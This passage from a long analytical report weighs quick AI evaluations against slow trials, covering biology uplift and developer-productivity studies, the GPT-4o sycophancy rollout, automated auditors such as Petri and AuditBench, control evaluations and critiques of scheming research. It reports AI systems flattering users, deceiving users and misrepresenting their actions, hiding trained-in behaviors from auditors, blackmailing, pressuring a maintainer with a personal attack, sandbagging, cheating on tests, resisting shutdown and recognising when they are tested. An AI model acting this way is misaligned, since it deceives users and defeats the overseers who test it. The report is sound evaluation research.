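Expert opinion, another quick substitute for a trial, predicted the trial's result poorly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists in the group predicted 30% and 40%, while people with a strong forecasting record came closer, at 8% and 16%. If the median forecast had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. However, that forecast also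 implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial can't rule out. The trial therefore refuted the forecast of how many novices would succeed with AI much more clearly than the forecast of how much AI would multiply success.

### Why the question tests pointed the other way

A trial done entirely on computers helps narrow down the explanation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 paper, novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score was 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. So novices can get useful answers from a model, at least when someone else has written the question. The exception was a long-form virology test, where the AI group scored 53.4% and the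 other group 58.2%, which is no real difference.

In the laboratory, participants had to write their own questions. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark items in technical language, and an expert can notice a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question where a novice may not. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, so lack of use is probably not the main explanation.

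Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models' mistakes contributed to the result, which many people had taken as evidence that biology depends on skills that only practice can teach. They reread the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a problem they could solve on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice.

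A quick test can cover the task of choosing pieces of DNA, so a benchmark that used vague, novice-style requests and checked the answers might have found the problem in days. The existing benchmarks were misleading partly because of the prompts they used, and a slow trial revealed this.

The older benchmarks were also more useful when models did badly on them. Righetti notes that companies could use them to help rule out risks as long as models scored below experts. A model that can't answer an expert's questions is unlikely to guide a novice through the same work, but answering them doesn't show that a model can.

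### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Quick evidence about programming was just as encouraging. Models were scoring well on software benchmarks, and experiments with made-up programming tasks had found speedups of 21% and 56%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this held for real work. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, and each task was randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI.

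Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed it had taken 80 minutes with AI, when the average was 119.

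The interval only just excludes zero, and the sample of developers is small and unusual. They knew their projects very well, and those projects have strict standards for new code. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't mean that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't speed up the same developers. The firmest finding is that the developers' own estimates of the effect were off by about 40 percentage points, much more than the uncertainty in the measurement.

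Another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), shows one reason why benchmark results had looked better than results in practice. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model's code passes automated checks. Project maintainers rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments. According to The Decoder, four maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of code from three projects. Unlike human developers, the AI agents had no chance to respond to criticism, so the study doesn't show whether they could have fixed the code.

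### A trial that lost its comparison group

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers returning from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

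The reason was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. One participant said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

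Suppose AI halves the time for a fifth of tasks and saves 4% on the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true average saving is about 13%. If developers keep that fifth out of the trial, the trial finds a saving of 4%, however many tasks it includes. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 6%. The estimate rises to 20% when the analyst deliberately makes assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that favor a high speedup.

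A trial design that worked in early 2025 had become biased within a year because the tools had become more useful, or at least more popular. A trial's rigor depends on circumstances as well as design, so a field that made one kind of trial its standard would have to keep checking that people still behave as the design assumes.

Quicker methods avoid this problem but have others. METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The transcripts were from January 2026, and the results came out in mid-February. By these estimates, people worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. The researcher believes the true gain is substantially lower and treats the figures as a soft upper limit, so they are compatible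 with almost any result the trial could have given.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone works on the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But the comparison only shows how much better one model is than another, and even a series of such comparisons can't measure the total effect of AI unless one of them includes people working without it. The study was also a pilot with a single task, on which progress is unusually easy to measure.

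### How old the results were

All of these trials described models that newer ones had already overtaken.

| Trial | When people used the models | Publication | Models | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
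| METR's second developer experiment | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Various tools of late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | 2026 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 |

The biology trial was out of date before it ended. Righetti counted four new frontier models released while it ran. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they came out, but had them for only the last weeks. Much of the delay came from work outside the laboratory. The sessions took eight weeks, publication followed almost six months later, and the whole project occupied four people for more than a year. As with EPA's chemical assessments, researchers could save a lot of time without shortening the experiment, and Righetti thinks a second trial would be quicker to set up.

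It's unclear how much the age of the biology result matters. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they cope better with badly written requests. The researchers think new trials could find a larger benefit. The forecasters expected little change. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. But they had just overestimated the effect of AI, and may have overcorrected.

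A decision-maker who had only the benchmarks in mid-2025 would have overestimated how much AI could help a novice, while one who relied on the trial in late 2026 might underestimate it. Underestimating is the more dangerous error in biology, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

### Using a trial to correct later quick tests

Some results of a trial remain useful after its models are outdated. Novices without AI will probably do about as well in a laboratory next year as they did in 2025, so their 6.6% success rate is still a useful baseline. Righetti says this baseline was a major point of disagreement before the trial. Evaluators can also give the participants' badly worded questions to each new model and check its advice. The trial took a year of work, but this test can be repeated in hours.

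A measured gap between a quick test and the real outcome can also be used to correct the quick test's results. If maintainers reject half of the code that passes a benchmark's checks, a score of 60% suggests that about 30% of the solutions are good enough to use. The developer trial can be used to correct self-reports in the same way. Developers believed that AI had reduced their time to 80% of normal when it had increased it to 119%, so their estimates were too low by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.49. If similar developers now say that AI halves their time, the corrected figure is 0.5 × 1.49, or about 0.74 of normal time, a saving of 26%. Given the trial's confidence interval alone, the saving could be anywhere from 13% to 36%.

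In a May 2026 survey by METR, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. It is hard to correct these figures using developers' errors in estimating time, because people may misjudge value by a different amount. METR calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence in its account of the method.

A correction can also go out of date. One trial measures the gap between virology scores and laboratory success at only one level of model capability, so researchers need at least a second trial, with a more capable model, to know whether the gap is constant. If newer models' better advice has narrowed it, an evaluator who still discounts high scores by the 2025 amount will understate the risk while seeming to have rigorous evidence.

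Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the benchmarks that evaluators run on every model in between. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once researchers have recruited the participants. Righetti considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than funding, and expects trials of expert teams working on new weapons to be much harder than trials of novices.

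The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and that a few months of higher risk are tolerable. Righetti excludes irreversible releases and cases where the possible harm between trials is too great. The proposal also helps only if stronger safeguards are ready when the result arrives, so Righetti wants developers to build them before a trial shows they are needed.

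## What quick safety evaluations have caught, missed and misread

Evaluators can rarely check a quick safety test against a trial. They usually learn whether the test was right from what users report after a release, from someone who reruns it, or from critics who read the transcripts. Hardly anyone publishes an account of a routine test that was correct and changed nothing, so the record is skewed and can't give an overall success rate for rough tests. Individual cases do show how these tests succeed and fail.

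### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update got through review. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

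Experienced staff had also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over this vague unease, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

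The measurements were also quick proxies, so this case doesn't show that intuition is better than measurement. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, not whether it was good for them. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train this version, and believes this probably contributed to the sycophancy. The A/B test therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had probably distorted the model. The staff's impressions came from a different source, so they could reveal an error that didn't show up in the ratings.

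OpenAI doesn't report how often its staff feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If they have doubts about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, a doubt multiplies the odds that an update is bad by four. If they also have doubts about 60% of good updates, rather than 20%, a doubt multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A developer could estimate these rates by recording staff impressions before every launch and comparing them a month later with how the update turned out.

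A vague doubt is also a reason to run a more specific test. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process didn't test for sycophancy. Someone could have written a few dozen conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, then compared how the old and new versions responded. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to the process and committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns, even when the A/B tests look good.

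### Questions written by a model

Tests for sycophancy had existed since 2022. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues had a language model write thousands of multiple-choice questions about how an AI system would behave, and crowd workers spot-checked them. In the sycophancy tests, an imaginary user describes their views and asks a question, and the score is how often the model prefers the answer the user would like. Perez and colleagues found that larger models agreed with users more, and reported that this was true even of base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants.

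The finding about base models did not hold for another company's models. *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post, reports that in a rerun of one of the tests, OpenAI's davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Agreement did not rise with size. One of the original researchers suggested that the two studies had scored the answers differently, but rescoring the answers gave much the same result. Matching the original prompt more closely raised davinci's figure to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%. Larger models from Google and Anthropic did score high on the test, so the original result probably holds for some developers' models but not in general.

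The correction was easy because the questions were public and anyone with access to a model could run them. The test had also identified a behavior that later became a problem in a very widely used product. It worked well as a way of finding out what to worry about, but its exact scores deserve less trust.

*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* examines another part of the same collection, with 24,500 questions about 16 tendencies such as seeking power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and models wrote the rest. The two sets should have given similar results because they covered the same tendencies, but the results differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. A developer who ran only one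 set could have reported that Haiku rarely seeks power or that it usually does, depending on the set. Repeated runs showed that the difference between the sets was too large to be chance in 14 of the 16 categories.

Both the human-written and model-written questions had faults, including missing answer choices and wrong answer keys. When another model graded the questions for quality, the model-written ones averaged 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. The researchers then had a newer model write fresh questions, which reduced the gap in results to 2 or 3 points, but only after they told it which topics the human writers had covered. So the choice of topics probably caused much of the disagreement. If a power-seeking score depends that heavily on whether the questions are about politics or supervision, an evaluator shouldn't report it as a single trait.

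The same researchers propose a quick check called limit testing, which asks a model to give the most power-seeking answers it can, and then the least. If its scores don't get close to 100% and 0%, some of the questions are probably confusing, mislabeled or so unpleasant that the model refuses to answer. Passing shows that the model can understand the questions, but not that its answers predict its behavior. All of these tests ask a model what it would do, which may differ from what it does when it has the chance.

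### Auditors that are also models

Newer tools automate the whole conversation. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a "judge" model then scores the transcript for problems such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* reports that the company has used the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI has used it to study whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will see the results as neutral.

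For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every model, and three judges scored each transcript. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Researchers who read its transcripts found that it often took actions nobody had requested and misrepresented them when questioned. This is a good use of a rough test because the scores showed researchers where to look, and they then checked what had happened. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A model's absolute score depends on how many scenarios give it a chance to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary.

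Petri can easily detect a large difference. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes using it to compare ordinary models with versions altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. A randomly chosen altered model scored higher for "concerning" behavior than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time, and ten reruns were enough for stable results. But the altered models complied with nearly everything, which made them about the easiest models for an auditor to flag.

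In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
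|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model tell more of the truth, in theory | 22.3% |
| Chat and a tool that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

Even the best tool missed the behavior in 42% of runs. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned the behavior from examples and then received stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a dangerous model would resemble. Every model tested had a behavior to find, so the figures also don't show how often the investigator would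 wrongly flag an ordinary model.

Repeating the same audit helps less than the average success rates suggest. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, four runs would find the behavior 83% of the time. But for one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and at that rate four runs would succeed only 23% of the time. With the text-continuation tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16. Petri's summaries lowered the overall success rate but raised it from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for models that defer to users who are wrong. An evaluator with time for four audits should therefore use different tools instead of running the best one four times.

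The judge makes mistakes too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compares one AI judge's labels with human labels on 320 outputs. The judge caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers and cleared 98.9% of the others. At those rates, if 10% of a model's answers were misaligned, the judge would flag 9.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 0.1% were misaligned, it would flag about 1.2%, nearly all of them false alarms. Error rates can also vary with the material. In a second check of 80 outputs that included borderline cases, an independent rater confirmed all 14 of the judge's detections but found 20 more that it had missed.

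*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tests an automated detector that decides whether an AI agent genuinely checked its own work. The detector's agreement with a human reviewer was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a further test, two people agreed with each other no better than that, so a better detector wouldn't solve the problem until people agree on what counts as checking.

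Evaluators can use a broad tool, Petri, to look for unexpected problems and a narrower one, Bloom, to measure the ones it finds. Bloom takes one behavior and estimates how often and how severely it occurs across many generated scenarios. Its scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own labels (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). But the two tools may share errors if they use similar judges. Desai and colleagues found that how similarly two benchmarks rank models is better predicted by whether both use an AI judge than by whether they cover the same subject.

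### Deciding when benchmarks no longer help

Low benchmark scores once helped developers rule out risks. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how this approach began to fail. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts. Developers then needed other evidence that their models were safe.

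One alternative is to assume that a model would cause harm if it could, and test whether the safeguards would stop it. Researchers at Redwood Research, who developed these "control evaluations", compare them to bank security. A bank expects a few tellers to be dishonest and makes it hard for any of them to steal. In the test, people propose ways for the model to get around the safeguards and see whether they work. They don't have to determine the model's goals, which is difficult, but the result is only as reliable as the attacks they come up with.

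Another alternative is to ask the staff who use the model. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

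Such a survey is quick, and it draws on months of real work that no benchmark covers. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if it were random, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the staff share. In the developer trial discussed earlier, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Employees may also know which answer would delay a release. It would help to make the survey anonymous, fix the questions in advance and ask for examples of tasks the model had failed.

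METR's time horizon avoids a single pass mark. METR estimates how long each task in its suite would take a skilled person, then fits a curve of the model's success rate against that time. In simplified form, the probability of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 8 hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Because the same scale covers weak and strong models, METR could follow progress over several years, and in 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months.

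The estimates become very uncertain for the best models because there are too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours precisely. METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and there are ten of them. By the simplified formula, a model with a 32-hour horizon would complete about 67% of them and a model with a 64-hour horizon about 80%, a difference of roughly one task.

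An evaluator can still use such a result to conclude that a model is well above a low threshold. The result is less helpful for deciding whether the model is below a high one, which is usually what a developer wants to show before a release. The tasks also mostly involve software, so a long horizon is weak evidence of whether a model could, for example, guide a novice through laboratory work.

### Scheming and talking apes

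The most serious criticism of rough safety tests concerns studies of whether models scheme against their developers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and colleagues work at UK AISI, which takes the risk of scheming seriously, and they say this is why they want better evidence.

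The ape research began with exciting anecdotes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every interaction and counted the signs. The videos showed that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. His longest "sentence", of 16 signs, repeatedly asked for an orange. A simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted. After Terrace published this, funders withdrew.

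Summerfield and colleagues make similar criticisms of research on scheming. The first is that it relies on anecdotes. In a famous example from 2023, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

They also object to missing or weak controls. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. A model that simply follows instructions would do the same. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the researchers' definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which could just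 be bad moves.

The remaining criticisms are that the studies lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming and that researchers overstate the results. For example, one paper concludes that models can recognize when they are being evaluated, but its experiment showed only that they can tell whether a transcript came from an evaluation. A model could classify transcripts correctly without recognizing that it is being evaluated itself.

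Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on several of the criticized studies, agreed with much of this. His main reply was that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for measuring how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because it is easy to get any behavior by asking for it. One clear demonstration can be enough to show that a model is capable of something sophisticated, provided it couldn't have happened by chance. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that a model always behaves well.

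Distinguishing what a model can do from what it usually does settles a good part of the dispute. In Anthropic's blackmail study, a model found out about an employee's affair and threatened to reveal it. Summerfield and colleagues object that the researchers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and had put it under strong pressure. Hubinger answers that the researchers ran the study as a stress test and said so prominently. The study is good evidence that the model's training hadn't ruled out blackmail, but almost no evidence of how often blackmail would happen in an office. The sandbagging study is also more useful than its critics allow. If a model can hide its skills on request, a dishonest developer could ask it to do so before an outside evaluation, whatever the model would do by itself.

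Hubinger strongly disagreed with Summerfield and colleagues about language. He thinks words such as "believe" and "want" make papers easier to understand and are often accurate, at least for the character a model is playing. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose own wishes can't be inferred from the role. Hubinger replies that the character matters for safety because users interact with it. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice of words matters less if a study states exactly what the model did and what it would have done under an innocent explanation.

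A later incident has made the blackmail scenario seem less far-fetched. Anthropic (2026) describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The incident shows that something similar can happen outside a contrived test, though, like the test, it doesn't show how common such behavior is.

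### What weak tests cost the field

Researchers sometimes defend alarming demonstrations by saying that they attract money and talent. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Harry Mayne expects these extra resources to outweigh those misdirected. His argument starts from what evaluations are for. Demonstrations that something can happen produce a list of possible threats. Measurements of how often each one occurs, and how bad it would be, then help people divide scarce funding and researchers among the threats.

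A test that exaggerates one threat takes resources away from others. Mayne says new money tends to stay with the threat that attracted it, so money raised by a frightening result about scheming won't go to research on AI's effects on society. Funders and the public may also stop believing researchers whose warnings turn out to be overstated. And if the first measurement was inflated, nobody can tell whether a later safety technique has improved anything. These harms mostly affect other researchers and come later, which may be why someone publishing a striking demonstration gives them too little weight. Mayne doesn't estimate how large they are.

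Peer-reviewed benchmarks can be weak tests too. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts, including Mayne, review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading peer-reviewed conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often including definitions of alignment concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

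A convenient source of test questions can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still fail with large numbers, so the exam is a poor test of general mathematical reasoning. Yet 38.2% of the benchmarks reused earlier benchmarks or human exams.

These percentages are approximate because the reviewers made judgment calls. When two of them independently coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out the tests that developers now run before releases. Haste alone probably doesn't explain the faults, since the researchers had months to write these papers and reporting a margin of error takes minutes.

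### Models that recognize tests

A rough test can also miss a danger because the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 60% of the tests, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 8%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to 20%.

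More realistic tests reduce this bias. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote unrealistic scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor revise anything implausible before the tested model sees it. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. In the example, a cut of that size would lower recognition from 60% to about 32% and raise the measured rate of misbehavior from 8% to about 14%, which is still below the true 20%.

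The measurement counts recognition only when a model puts it into words. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce unspoken recognition too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. The more realistic scenarios also hid opportunities for misbehavior among ordinary details, so some models failed to notice them. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could mistake this for better behavior.

Newer models still often recognize that they are being tested, as the Claude Mythos 5.2 figures cited earlier show. Axios reported in July 2026 that models were also cheating more in evaluations, according to the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan. An evaluator can at least report results separately for transcripts with and without signs of recognition. If misbehavior is much more common in transcripts without those signs, the overall rate is probably an underestimate. Similar rates are mildly reassuring,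 although the model may have recognized some tests without saying so.

### Tests that affected outsiders

In 2026, some safety tests caused the kind of trouble they were supposed to predict, and at least two reached people who had no part in them. One example was the Hugging Face breach. In October, UK AISI reported another, in which a model with internet access had acted against a real software project during one of the institute's own tests. The institute said that no harm had resulted.

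The earlier calculations of a test's value leave out this risk. The quick test in the 26-week example saved 16 units. If running it carried a 1% chance of an escape that did 2,000 units of harm, the expected harm would be 20 units, making the test worse than no test. Better containment would change that, but more careful measurement would not. The chance of an escape also grows with the number of runs, so quick tests that are run often need better containment than a test that is run occasionally.

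Evaluators can therefore cut back on samples, polish and even controls, but not on isolating the model, limiting its internet access or monitoring it. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to contain something much more intelligent than its designers. If a team has three days for a test and needs all three to set up adequate isolation, it should run the test without dangerous tools or not run it at all.

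### Rough work that others can build on

The useful studies in this record made claims that their evidence could support. In one scheming study, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers wrote that they had a single example and drew no conclusions about how likely the behavior was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues point out that such caveats don't stop others from citing a result as stronger evidence. Putting the limits in the title or first sentence makes them harder to leave out.

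Adding a control is often quick too. Several studies give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a set of mathematics problems and shutting itself down. The model sometimes keeps working, so it seems to be resisting shutdown. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert but also telling it that another is better. If the model recommends the other dessert as often as it ignores the shutdown command, the shutdown result probably reflects confusing instructions. If it ignores the shutdown command far more often, the original finding becomes much more convincing. An evaluator could run this comparison in an afternoon with the same software.

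Follow-up matters because even a careful team will miss some of its own errors. In 2026, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reported tripling Petri's "realism win rate", which measures how often a judge model picks a test transcript as the more realistic of two. *Measuring eval awareness* then reported that judges tend to favor whichever transcript comes second, and that the win rate often makes tests look more realistic than they are. It recommends using the win rate only alongside other measures. The first paper's method may still make tests more realistic, but the size of the improvement is now in doubt, and other evaluators know this before they have built much on the method.

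Before running a quick test, an evaluator can decide which result would trigger a larger study, who will carry it out and when. OpenAI's reviewers had no such plan for an update that merely felt off, so they could only launch it or hold it back.

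## How much rigor standards and laws should require, and when

Evaluators can fix a fault in their own quick test the next day, but changing a test takes much longer once a law or standard gives its result legal consequences. This is because developers have planned around the test, competitors want equal treatment, and a company whose release is blocked may sue. The legal consequences also give developers a stronger reason to train their models to score well. Lawmakers and standards bodies therefore must decide how much rigor to demand, and whether to prescribe particular tests or only rules for designing, running and reporting them.

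### When a regulator may require a test

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. EU law also requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate to the purpose of those demands. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains what this principle means for AI tests. Mougan and Morlock work at the European AI Office, which oversees these developers, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

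Under the principle, a required evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it gives people enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues would look at how realistic the evaluation is, whether it can detect meaningful differences in performance, how closely it relates to the risk, and whether it follows sound measurement practice. These are all matters of degree, so a rough test can be suitable.

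An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden. The burden includes the resources needed to build and run the test, and any intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. If evaluations A and B are equally informative, but A takes two days and B takes five, then B is unnecessary. Evaluation C takes ten days but is more informative than A, so a regulator could still justify it. A and C are on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where nobody can get more information without adding to the burden.

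Balance means choosing a point on that frontier. The choice depends on how dangerous the model might be, how sure anyone is of that, how much the developer can afford, and how far the developer caused its own difficulties. A company that sets itself a tight release date therefore has a weak case for claiming a proper test takes too long.

The main difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure how informative an evaluation is. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the final choice to informed judgment. Value of information, from decision theory, is an obvious candidate, but it depends on the decision as well as the test. In the 26-week example, the quick test was valuable at one level of weekly harm and worthless at a much higher one. A regulator therefore couldn't rank evaluations once and use that ranking for every model.

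### Starting with a cheap screen

Mougan and colleagues suggest tiered testing, which starts with tests that need few resources and moves to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. They illustrate it with three evaluations of whether a model could help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

HonestCyberEval is the cheapest of the three evaluations. It directs the model to sections of code in which the designers have planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers don't get such hints, so a model that succeeds needs a harder test. BountyBench more closely matches the conditions security experts work in, but evaluators have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers more flaws and more kinds of flaws, and gives the strongest statistical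 evidence, but it appears to be the most expensive. Each of the three can provide information that the others can't provide for less, so all three are on the cost-information frontier. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default and one of the others if there were signs of higher risk.

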